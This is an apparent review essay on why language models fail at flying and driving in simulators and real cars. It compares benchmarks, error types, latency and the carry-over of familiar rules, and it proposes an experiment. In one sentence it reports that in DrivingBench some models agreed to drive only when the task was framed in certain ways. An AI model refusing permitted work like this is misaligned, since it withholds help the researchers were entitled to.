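Suppose a model centres the yoke at the target heading and the aircraft turns past it. The model may be applying a habit from driving, or it may not know how an aircraft responds. *PilotBench* (2026) compared language models with conventional forecasting programs on 708 real flights by light aircraft. The language models predicted the aircraft's state less precisely, and their predictions became much worse during climbs and approaches.

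A model may also misread the scene. According to *VLA-AN* (2025), which presents a navigation system for drones, most vision models learn from still images and video filmed on the ground, and they make spatial errors with a drone's fast-moving view. These errors also come from moving to a new domain. But if a model misjudges its height and then acts correctly for the height it perceived, the error is in its perception, not in its rule for acting.

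A model can also choose the right control and direction but push too hard or too long. This is a different mistake from domain confusion, but published error counts do not always separate the two. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on missions rebuilt from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, has one error category for both choosing the wrong control or direction and using the right one by the wrong amount. Steering an aircraft with the rudder and banking slightly too far could therefore fall into the same category.

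Latency can turn a correct decision into a wrong one because the aircraft keeps moving while the model responds. The model may also be inconsistent, choosing correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Domain confusion can be intermittent too, so the failure rate alone cannot distinguish it from inconsistency. The direction of the errors is more informative, because a model applying a driving rule should mostly make the mistakes a driver would make, while random errors should vary in direction.

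### A hard case: cutting the throttle while sinking

One attempt in the tests by Chen and colleagues shows how hard the distinction can be. GPT-6.1-Sol was near a runway, 18.6 metres above the ground and sinking at 9.3 metres per second, when it held down the S key for one second. In the game, S brakes a car but reduces the throttle of an aeroplane. The aircraft kept sinking almost as fast, and it crashed after the model raised the nose too late.

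A driving habit would explain this mistake well, since the vehicle was moving too fast and the model pressed the key that slows a car. Other controls in the game also make this sort of mistake easy. The A and D keys steer a car, but in an aeroplane they move the rudder, and separate keys control the bank.

However, the benchmark's list of controls gives S as the key that reduces an aeroplane's throttle and slows it down, so the model had the correct meaning of the key. Under the standard instructions, models should also touch down and then use S to stop. GPT-6.1-Sol may have applied this instruction a moment too early. Pilots also slow down just before touchdown, but they level off from the descent as well, which this model failed to do in time. The throttle cut could therefore come from a correct rule about landing, applied at the wrong time and without the nose-up command that should go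 with it. Chen and colleagues describe the problem as a late correction of the descent.

Latency is an unlikely cause, because the game paused while the model was computing. The length of the key press mattered because, at that rate of descent, the aircraft was two seconds from the ground, and the single command took one of those seconds. The case is compatible with domain confusion but does not demonstrate it, and further study of this one key press would not settle the question.

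### An experiment to separate the causes

The remedy depends on the cause of the error. If a model does not know a rule, developers can state it in the instructions. If it misreads images, they can give it instrument readings. Taking a majority vote among several copies of the model reduces random errors but does little when all the copies apply the same wrong rule.

An experiment could begin by ruling out three of the rival explanations. The simulator would pause while the model computes, which removes latency. It would supply height, speed, bank and heading as numbers, so the model does not have to interpret pictures. It would also offer a short list of fixed-size commands, to prevent inputs that are too large or too small.

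The researchers would then choose situations in which a driver and a pilot should act differently. For example, the aircraft reaches its target heading at 30 degrees of bank, and the model can

- centre the yoke, as a driver would
- turn the yoke the opposite way, which is correct
- turn it further into the bank
- reduce the throttle

If the errors were random, about a third would fall on the driving option, because it is one of three wrong answers. A much larger share would suggest that the model is applying a driving rule, but would not prove it, since the model may instead be centring the controls because that is the most cautious choice. The set therefore needs situations in which the driving answer is not the cautious one, such as a turn in which the speed falls and the turn rate has to stay the same. A driver would turn the wheel further, but a pilot has to reduce the bank, because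 banking more steeply while slowing down would bring the aircraft closer to a stall.

Next, the researchers would change the names of the controls. One group of runs would use "steering wheel" and "brake", a second would use "yoke" and "throttle", and a third would use neutral names such as "control 1" and "control 2". All the instructions would say that the vehicle is an aeroplane in flight and explain what each control does. If driving errors were common with the car names and rare with the neutral ones, the names would be causing them, because nothing else would differ between the groups.

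Reversing the controls in half the runs would show whether the model follows the instructions or its habits. In those runs, turning the control left would roll the aircraft right, and the instructions would say so. A model that kept using the normal direction would be acting from habit, but the habit could come from flying or driving. A fictional aircraft that levels its wings whenever the pilot centres the yoke would help distinguish the two. A model with a driving rule should do well in this aircraft and badly in the normal one, while a model that is guessing should do badly in both.

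In half of all runs, the instructions would also state the correct rule, for example that centring the yoke does not end the turn. If the errors then disappear, the model probably lacked the rule or failed to retrieve it. Domain confusion would still be possible, because a model without a rule for flying may use the one for driving. If driving errors persist when the instructions state the rule, missing knowledge is a poor explanation. The researchers should also test the model on the rule in a separate conversation, so that the question does not serve as a reminder. A model that answers correctly there but still centres the yoke to end a turn in the simulator would resemble the students Dubois describes.

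| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Domain confusion | Mostly driving errors, more of them with car names; success in the fictional aircraft |
| Ignorance | Errors spread over the wrong options; fewer when the rule is stated |
| Misperception | Fewer errors with numbers than with pictures |
| Wrong-sized inputs | Fewer errors with commands of fixed size |
| Latency | Fewer errors when the simulator pauses |
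| Inconsistency | Different choices in identical situations, with no lean towards driving |

Combining three sets of names, two mappings, and a rule that is either stated or withheld gives twelve conditions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in driving errors from 30 to 20 percent between two conditions, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 290 independent runs per condition, or roughly 3,500 in total. The runs should cover many different situations, because repeating one turn 290 times would only show how the model handles that turn. Comparing numbers with pictures, and a paused simulator with a running one, would take more runs.

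*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) already uses parts of this design. It changes a game's visible form while keeping the underlying rule, and compares the results with runs in which the game stays the same. Opus 5 applied a rule from earlier opponents to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new opponent from scratch. A test for domain confusion also needs runs that change the rule while keeping the game's appearance.

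*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same scene, starting point and goal while changing who or what was moving: a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot, a drone, a blind person or a wheelchair user. For example, a low barrier that a walking robot can get round may block a wheelchair. The models often failed to adapt their routes and safety criteria to the user, but the results don't show whether they applied one body's rules to another or never knew the right rules. The drone also stayed at a fixed height, so the test left out most of what makes flying different from driving.

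## Familiar rules applied to altered problems, from street maps to medicine

Researchers have often tested what language models do when a familiar problem changes slightly, though nobody has yet shown a model flying an aeroplane like a car. *BrainBench* (2026) describes someone who wants to wash a car at a nearby car wash. Walking is good advice for most short trips, but a model that recommends it here is wrong because the car has to get to the car wash. On questions like this, which contain an unstated physical constraint, the tested models were right only 40 percent of the time on average.

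The models presumably learned that a car has to be present to be washed. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to their failing to use this knowledge when a more common pattern suggests another answer. If that is correct, confusing flying with driving would be one case of a general tendency.

### Why a frequent pattern can win

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. If the network gives the actual next token a probability of q, it receives a penalty of −ln q, and the software adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the average penalty. Suppose that descriptions of how to end a turn continue with "centre the controls" in 99 percent of cases, because they are about cars, and with "turn the controls the other way" in 1 percent, because they are about aircraft. If the network ignores the type of vehicle and gives the first continuation a probability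 of q, its average penalty is

−0.99 ln q − 0.01 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.99, where it equals 0.056. A network that always took the vehicle into account could reduce it to zero, a reduction of only 0.056. If cars and aircraft were equally common in the text, the reduction would be 0.69, about twelve times as much. Training therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn a distinction when one of the two rules is rare.

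A network can apply the more common rule even after it has learned when each rule applies. If texts about driving are 99 times as common as texts about flying, and a phrase in the input is 20 times as likely to appear in a text about flying as in one about driving, the odds are still about five to one in favour of driving. The word "aeroplane" would normally be enough to identify the subject as flying, so mistakes should be more likely when the clues are weaker. This calculation is only an illustration, because developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems.

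If the explanation is right, a model's errors should mostly follow the familiar rule. They should also be more common when the altered rule is rare in the training text.

### Counting in base 9 and rotating the compass

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks that language models did well. One task was adding two-digit numbers. In base 9, a column carries over at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63, not 62. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 percent of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9.

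GPT-4 had mostly understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes next in base 9, which requires knowing when to carry over, and 90 percent of its answers were correct.

The gap was larger when GPT-4 had to give the coordinates of objects from descriptions that used north, south, east and west. Its accuracy fell from 98 percent with the usual compass to 9 percent when the researchers rotated the compass by 180 degrees. Yet when they asked directly where the new directions pointed, it was right every time. A pilot with reversed controls could make the same kind of mistake, knowing which way they work but still moving them the usual way.

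The results also fit the prediction about rare rules. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although those are closer to base 10. When only north and south changed places, its accuracy on directions was still 71 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some plotting software has a vertical axis that points down.

However, accuracy alone does not show that the familiar rule caused the errors. In the sum above, an answer of 62 would suggest that the model had used base 10, while 64 would look like an ordinary arithmetic mistake. Some of the altered tasks may also be harder, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. After 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent, so much of the problem was probably a lack of practice, which more examples in the prompt could remedy. The study tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

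*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives more direct evidence, because it examines the models' written reasoning. The researchers changed a rule in standard problems and stated the new rule explicitly. In the cases they describe, the models ignored the new rule and reasoned from what they had memorised. These cases show that carry-over happens, but not how often, because they were selected as failures.

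### Riddles without the trick

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

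The models answered 84.9 percent of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. In 90.8 percent of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if the riddle still contained a trick. The better a model could recite an original riddle from memory, the more often it got that riddle right and the altered version wrong. This test gives the clearest evidence of carry-over among those with altered rules, because it shows the direction of the errors and links them to memorised text.

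Fascendini and colleagues also tested 100 people, who, unlike the models, did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5 percent of them and 50.5 percent of the originals. The comparison on the original riddles is unfair to the people, because the researchers excluded their answers to riddles they already knew, while the models had often memorised the riddles. Still, people got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong, so a model that makes some mistakes on them is not necessarily worse than a person.

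Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that the trick was gone, while each of the other models treated more than a third of the altered riddles as if they still had one. None of the models used its extended reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and they might have done better with it on.

### A city map learned from taxi routes

A model can also fail after a small change because it never learned the structure behind the familiar pattern. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this with taxi routes in Manhattan, an area with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks, of the same general type as language models, on lists of turns without a map. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, a network had to predict the next turn.

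One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes found a valid route between new pairs of places 99 percent of the time, and the shortest one 97 percent of the time. The researchers then added detours, with a 1 percent chance at each turn of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the share of valid routes fell to 69 percent.

That drop is larger than it looks. The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of the test routes would have had one. A single detour was apparently enough to ruin most routes. Another network was trained on 91 million random walks through the city, which included many roundabout routes. It still produced valid routes 99 percent of the time with the same rate of detours, and 74 percent of the time when the researchers replaced three turns in four.

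Before the detours, nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, but this is weak evidence that they understood the street map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because columns are rarely full. In a cockpit, a long series of permitted switch settings would be similarly weak evidence that a model understood the fault.

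Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. The map contained impossible streets, some of which would have to pass over others. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and reached a different conclusion. They could reliably identify the taxi's position from the network's internal activity at 99.6 percent of intersections. When they altered the internal signal for the position, the network usually chose a turn that suited the new position. The network therefore had a good map and used it, but on long, unusual rides the position signal weakened and the network confused one intersection with another. Strengthening the signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

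The network trained on shortest routes did lack a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in it by the same method. It failed because it lacked knowledge of the streets. The random-walk network failed like a pilot who has the right chart but is wrong about the aircraft's position, and neither network applied the rules of another city.

This difference in training data also matters for teaching a model to fly. Recordings of routine flights would contain few examples of recovering from a bad approach, just as shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

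### From planetary orbits to the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the positions of planets also learns why they move as they do. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with errors thousands of times smaller than those from assuming each planet stayed where it was.

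They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were wrong. In three of them, the force did not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task itself was solvable.

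In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training. When their network received only the last two positions, its internal activity encoded the force almost exactly.

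The network that received the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse instead, and it predicted the orbits more accurately than the network that represented the force. A rule based on ellipses works as long as a planet moves under its sun's gravity alone, but it would fail for a spacecraft that fired its engine. Like the shortest-route network, the ellipse network lacks knowledge that it never needed in training.

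These networks were trained only on orbits, while the training data of a general-purpose language model includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the path of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the instructions did not say that the values were forces, so the models first had to infer what the numbers meant, which is a flaw if the test is meant to show whether they can apply Newton's law.

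No one seems to have repeated the orbit test on the newest language models. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) addresses the related question of whether models use a familiar formula outside the range where it holds. An example in flying would be the rule that raising the nose increases lift, which stops being true at the critical angle of attack.

On one set of problems, with extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 scored 12 to 32 points lower outside a formula's range than inside it. On another set, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable drop. Extended reasoning helped some models and hurt others. It reduced the drop for the largest Gemma 4 model from 28 to 13 points but increased it for three other models. The physical mechanism in the problem explained 44 percent of the variation in accuracy outside the formulas'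 range. A model that handles one exception correctly may therefore fail on another, so developers would have to test a cockpit model on each important exception separately.

### Altered exam questions and unusual patients

In medicine, giving the familiar answer to an altered problem can harm a patient. In 2025, a team led by Suhana Bedi at Stanford University took 100 questions from a standard set of medical exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a clinician checked every question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was the only correct answer.

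PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models, which included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 of the 68 altered questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26.

A model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases would make such errors, because it would pick the most familiar of the remaining options. But the test also changes the task, since the model has to reject every other option instead of finding the best one. It may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely right in exams. That habit would also be carry-over, but it would do no harm in a clinic, where there is no list of options to choose from. The study therefore shows that exam scores overstate what the models can do, but it is only weak evidence that they would apply the wrong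 medical rule to a patient.

*MedEinst* (2026) avoids this problem by altering the patient's case to include a detail that makes the usual diagnosis wrong. It then counts how often a model gives that diagnosis anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 60.9 percent of the time. Larger models were no more robust, and some of the best at ordinary diagnosis were among the most easily misled. Because the test counts how often models wrongly give the usual answer, it is better evidence of carry-over than the exam study.

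The name comes from the Einstellung effect, which psychologists first described in people who kept using a practised method when a simpler one would have worked. Doctors can make the same mistake, so a fair comparison would give them the same cases.

A February 2026 test of emergency advice comes closer to real use. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai studied ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health advice service for the public. According to TechBriefly (2026), they wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race, gender or insurance, for a total of 960 conversations.

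ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

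Missing knowledge does not explain all of these errors. Digital Health Insights reports a case of early respiratory failure in which the chatbot described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. The chatbot may have carried over a rule from mild cases, where most people can safely wait, or its threshold for an emergency may have been too high. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed pairs of cases that differed only in the decisive symptom. The 52 percent figure is also based on far fewer than 960 separate emergencies, because each case appears in 16 conversations.

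Other errors in medicine have little to do with familiar rules. Technology Networks reports on a study in which 21 models played the role of a doctor. When given all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time. They did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses and deciding which tests to order. Emergencies in a simulated cockpit pose the same difficulty.

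### When earlier learning helps

Training on one task often helps with another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained a network on records of the board game Othello to predict the next move. They then taught it to answer new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. It was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for an identical network that had never seen the game. Networks trained on Othello often failed to learn the exact position of the pieces, but Vafa and colleagues found that these networks learned enough about the board to work out which moves were legal, which also helped with other questions.

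In the tests by Wu and colleagues, models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the altered version too. The size of the gap depends on the subject. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to work out the long-term consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 scored highest (64.6), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.1). All the models did better on questions about science and technology, where stable laws often determine what follows. That is mildly encouraging for flying, which depends heavily on such laws. However, low scores in this test could also come from the length of the causal chains.

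Some rules of driving also apply to flying. A faster vehicle needs more room to turn, and the person in control has to look further ahead. A model that had learned this from driving would have less to learn about flying, but it could still mistakenly centre the yoke to end a turn, as a driver would centre a steering wheel. Training on driving could therefore raise a model's average score on a flying test while making it worse at the few manoeuvres where the rules conflict.

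## The same models tested at driving and at flying

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested six models on driving and flying missions from *Grand Theft Auto V*, using the same controls for both. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 71.7 percent of its attempts at driving tasks and 8.3 percent of its attempts at flying tasks. Three experienced players succeeded in 90.0 and 45.8 percent. The model's success rate was therefore 80 percent of the human rate for driving but only 18 percent of it for flying.

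### Eight flying tasks

Chen and colleagues rebuilt parts of the missions in a separate 3D world, where software can check whether an attempt succeeded. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and returns key presses of up to one second each. The simulation then pauses until the next response, so the model can take as long as it needs. Each attempt lasts up to 300 steps.

In a driving task, the model usually has to bring a vehicle within 24 metres of a destination, by any route. In a flying task, it has to board the aircraft, take off, complete an objective such as passing through a series of points in order, land in the right place and stay stopped for two seconds. It gets no credit for completing only some of these steps.

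GPT-6 Astra attempted each of the eight flying tasks three times and succeeded in 2 of 24 flights. The three players each attempted every task once and succeeded in 11 of 24. If all these flights were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the flights repeated only eight tasks.

The spread of GPT-6 Astra's scores implies that it had no successful flights in one of its three runs through the tasks, so its pass^3 for flying was zero.

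Even GPT-6 Astra's two successes depended on Codex, OpenAI's harness for agents, which keeps a long history of the attempt and summarises it when it grows too long. In a simpler setup that kept at most ten screenshots, the model succeeded in 66.7 percent of driving attempts and in no flights. None of the other five models completed a flight in either setup, although GPT-6.1-Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at driving when it used Codex.

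### What the gap between road and air shows

Flying was harder for people too, so the two percentages are difficult to compare. Odds, the number of successes per failure, are one way to allow for this. On the road, the players had 54 successes and 6 failures, and GPT-6 Astra had 43 and 17, so the players' odds were 3.6 times the model's. In the air, the players' odds were 9.3 times the model's. The model's disadvantage still looks larger in the air, but with so few flights, the difference between 3.6 and 9.3 could easily be chance.

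The length of the flying tasks also widens the gap. Suppose a flight has four stages and a pilot completes each one with probability p. The probability of completing the whole flight is p⁴. The human score of 45.8 percent corresponds to p = 0.82 and the model's 8.3 percent to p = 0.54, so on each stage the model would reach 65 percent of the human level. The four equal stages are only an assumption, but they illustrate how a moderate difference in skill can become a large difference in the final score. The final score still matters most for safety, because a flight that fails at the last stage ends in a crash.

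GPT-6 Astra's results on other tasks suggest a better explanation than anything specific to aircraft.

| Task | People | GPT-6 Astra | Model's share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to a destination | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Following a moving target | 100% | 94.4% | 94% |
| Driving to a destination | 90.0% | 71.7% | 80% |
| Stopping another vehicle | 82.1% | 41.0% | 50% |
| Evading the police | 81.3% | 25.0% | 31% |
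| Flying | 45.8% | 8.3% | 18% |

To stop another vehicle, the model has to drive into its path and keep blocking it. People found this much easier than flying, but GPT-6 Astra reached only half their score. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 15.4 percent of these attempts, or 19 percent of the human score, which is about as far behind people as GPT-6 Astra was when flying. Because these failures happened while driving, they cannot be explained by the models confusing an aircraft with a car.

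The models mostly did worse when they had to keep adjusting to something that moved, on the ground or in the air. Domain confusion could still add to their failures in flight, but the test had no condition to separate it from other explanations, such as missing knowledge. A fairer comparison would use driving tasks that people fail about as often as the flying tasks. If models still did much worse in the air, the cause would more likely be something about aircraft.

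### Most first errors concerned control

Chen and colleagues also looked for the first error in each of 900 attempts (one per model on each of 150 tasks) and could identify and classify it in 565.

| Type of first error | Meaning | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misreading objects, roads or the map | 112 | 20% |
| Planning | Skipping a step or repeating a strategy that does not work | 96 | 17% |
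| Calibration | Using the wrong control or direction, or the wrong amount | 157 | 28% |
| Regulation | Acting too early or too late, or ignoring a change in speed or distance | 200 | 35% |

Calibration and regulation together account for 63 percent of first errors, so the models seem to have more trouble controlling a movement than recognising where to go. However, the count covers every kind of task, including shooting at still pictures, with no separate figures for flying.

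One of the driving errors did not involve confusion with another domain. Kimi-K3 was approaching a bend at 24 metres per second when it pressed the accelerator and steered right for one second. The car sped up to about 30 metres per second, turned 67 degrees and reached the edge of the road. The model then kept accelerating without correcting the steering.

The failed landing by GPT-6.1-Sol, in which it cut the throttle while sinking fast, also involved bad timing. To stop a descent at speed v within a height h, an aircraft needs a steady upward acceleration of

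a = v² / 2h

At 18.6 metres above the ground and sinking at 9.3 metres per second, the aircraft needed an upward acceleration of 2.3 metres per second squared to stop its descent before hitting the ground. A real aircraft would get this from lift equal to 1.24 times its weight. A second later, the aircraft was at 9.4 metres and still sinking at 9.2 metres per second. It now needed lift of 1.46 times its weight, but the model raised the nose only briefly.

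GPT-6 Astra resumed progress within ten steps after 66 percent of its first errors, compared with 49 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol and 22 to 26 percent for the other four models. But it recovered from only 20 percent of its perception errors, probably because a correction based on the same misreading is likely to be wrong too. Even a recovery within ten steps could be too slow in flight, because ten steps can take up to ten seconds of game time and GPT-6.1-Sol's aircraft had two seconds left before it reached the ground.

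### When the simulation does not pause

Chen and colleagues repeated the 3D tasks with GPT-6.1-Sol without pausing the game while the model computed. Its overall success rate fell from 62.1 to 39.8 percent. It still completed every walking and indoor task, but its success rate at following, stopping or evading others dropped to zero. The totals imply that its combined successes on the road, water and flying tasks fell by about half, from 25 to 12 per run. The test cannot show how much latency harms flying, because the model completed no flights even with pauses.

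Without pauses, an average attempt had 32 steps and lasted 448 seconds, or 14 seconds per step. Each key press took at most one second. An aircraft cruising at 40 metres per second would travel more than 500 metres between commands.

Shorter commands helped a little when the game did pause. Limiting key presses to half a second raised the success rate to 66.3 percent, because the model saw the results of its actions more often. A two-second limit lowered the rate to 60.5 percent. The model could have kept its key presses short under the longer limit, but two thirds of its actions lasted more than a second. Developers may therefore have to limit how long each action lasts themselves.

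Some robots need much faster control than any current language model can provide. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints takes about 83 commands per second. The models they tested produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) paused the physics simulation and called GPT-6 Astra 250 times to produce 30 seconds of robot movement. The calls averaged 40 seconds each and took nearly three hours in total. A stable aircraft in calm air tolerates slow control better than a legged robot because it tends to level itself from a shallow bank, but this stability doesn't help in a landing flare or a stall.

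A robot arm on a table can wait for its next command, so a delay does not itself cause it to drop or hit anything. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took 7.8 minutes per attempt on one set of simulated arm tasks, about nine times as long as models built for such work.

Dividing the work between models can reduce the effect of latency. When Park and colleagues had one frontier model control four drones, each step took about 7 seconds, so the drones moved about eight times a minute. They then had the same model write orders for four copies of the faster Gemini Robotics-ER 2, each flying one drone. The drones moved 29 times a minute, and the success rate with Gemini 3.7 Flash in command rose from 50 to 93 percent. Some of this gain may have come from giving each drone its own model, because small models with little delay also did better as commanders.

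### Training on walking

Chen and colleagues also tested whether practice at one task carries over to others. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 50 newly generated walking tasks, rewarding it for reaching the destination and, to a lesser extent, for getting closer. Its success rate on walking tasks it had not seen rose from 54.2 to 72.9 percent. It also improved at climbing, from 46.7 to 73.3 percent, and at tasks in the water, from 57.6 to 69.7 percent. Its success rate on 100 tasks in the original game rose from 15 to 23 percent.

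Driving stayed at 3.3 percent and flying at 0 percent. After training, the model was more likely to try something else when an action had no effect. This helps a walker stuck behind an obstacle but is less useful in a vehicle already moving too fast.

The result shows no positive transfer from walking to vehicles, but it cannot rule out negative transfer to flying, because the flying score was already zero and could not fall. Shooting accuracy did fall, from 73.6 to 68.1 percent. To find out whether training on driving helps or harms flying, researchers would have to take a model that already completes some flights and train it on driving.

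### Four models in a real car

Unlike a simulator, which can pause while a model decides what to do, a real car keeps moving. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park. Each model could request camera pictures, stop the car, or set the steering, speed and duration of a movement. The car followed each command until a new one replaced it, and braked if the time ran out first. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake pedal.

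Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation. After a failure, the researchers asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong. Some models agreed to drive only when the researchers presented the task in certain ways.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Median delay before a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
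| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

The percentages show how far along the course the car got. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. It averaged less than half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a human driver would need well under a minute.

When GPT-6 Astra issued a command, the car had typically travelled about 4 metres since the camera took the latest picture the model had received. In Grok 4.6's second attempt, the car rolled 7.4 metres in the 17 seconds between the model's last picture and its last command, and it crossed the line of cones.

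Claude Fable 5.1 avoided much of this problem by letting the car stop while the model was thinking. In its third attempt, the car was moving only 27 percent of the time. However, turns from a standstill built up slowly because the steering motor worked only once the car was rolling. This strategy would not work in an aeroplane unless an autopilot kept it on a safe path between commands.

Latency does not explain the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as fast as GPT-6 Astra and did worst, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the slowest and came second.

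Perception was a bigger problem at the start of the course. In eight of the eleven attempts, the model misjudged which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on, and none of these eight got past the first turn. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, assumed the colour of a cone showed which side of the lane it marked.

Poor planning ended the two failed attempts that got furthest. GPT-6 Astra decided too early that the car was aligned, sped up, and had too little room left for a right turn. Claude Fable 5.1 entered the same turn with only 30 percent steering, relying on a picture that was 20 seconds old.

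The car also caused some of the problems. A command for full steering typically turned the wheel 129 degrees instead of 180, and when starting from rest, the car sometimes went much faster than the model had requested. The instructions also listed the time for a 90-degree turn at one metre per second as about 60 seconds, when it should have been about 25.

Each model had only one conversation, and the models ran in three different harnesses, so the ranking could change if the test were repeated. The scores also depend on the researchers' decision to count progress as long as the car stayed within 4 metres of the centre of the lane. With a limit of 3 metres, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt would have scored 17 percent instead of 49.

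### Explaining a mistake and correcting it

The models mostly explained their failures correctly, but only two then drove much better. GPT-6 Astra proposed shorter, slower movements near bends. On its second attempt, it drove at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second, looked at the camera pictures 33 times instead of 13, and finished the course. Claude Fable 5.1 worked out which side of the diagonal line to drive on and got past the first turn.

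GPT-5.6 Sol identified its reliance on the cones' colours as a mistake. Its plan for the third attempt was to ignore the colours and follow the continuous line of cones on the left. It then issued two commands to drive straight ahead and failed at the same place as before.

Grok 4.6 concluded that it should send each new command before the previous one ran out, but on its next attempt it again let each command expire before sending another. Its long delay made these gaps harder to avoid, but it could have chosen longer durations, since the controls allowed up to 60 seconds.

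These models are like the student pilots who know what the yoke does but still try to steer with it on the ground. A cockpit model that correctly explains its error may therefore repeat it, and only another test can show whether its behaviour has changed.

A model can make its answer worse by reviewing it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 tasks involving space, planning and robot control in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* When models checked their own answers, they sometimes replaced correct judgements with wrong ones. When they repaired a faulty program, sometimes it ran again but still didn't complete the task.

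Huang and colleagues also found that understanding a scene does not guarantee acting successfully in it. Qwen-Max and OpenAI's Astra model scored almost the same on spatial questions, at 68.9 and 69.4 percent. But on tasks that required a sequence of actions, Qwen-Max succeeded 36.9 percent of the time and Astra 80.3 percent.

Newer models seem to learn better from failed attempts. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, Berman and colleagues found that most newer Claude models were no better than older ones on the first try but improved more on later tries. A model can't be allowed to fail on an aircraft with passengers, so it would have to make its failed attempts in a simulator and apply the lessons to the real flight.

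### Tests with other robots and drones

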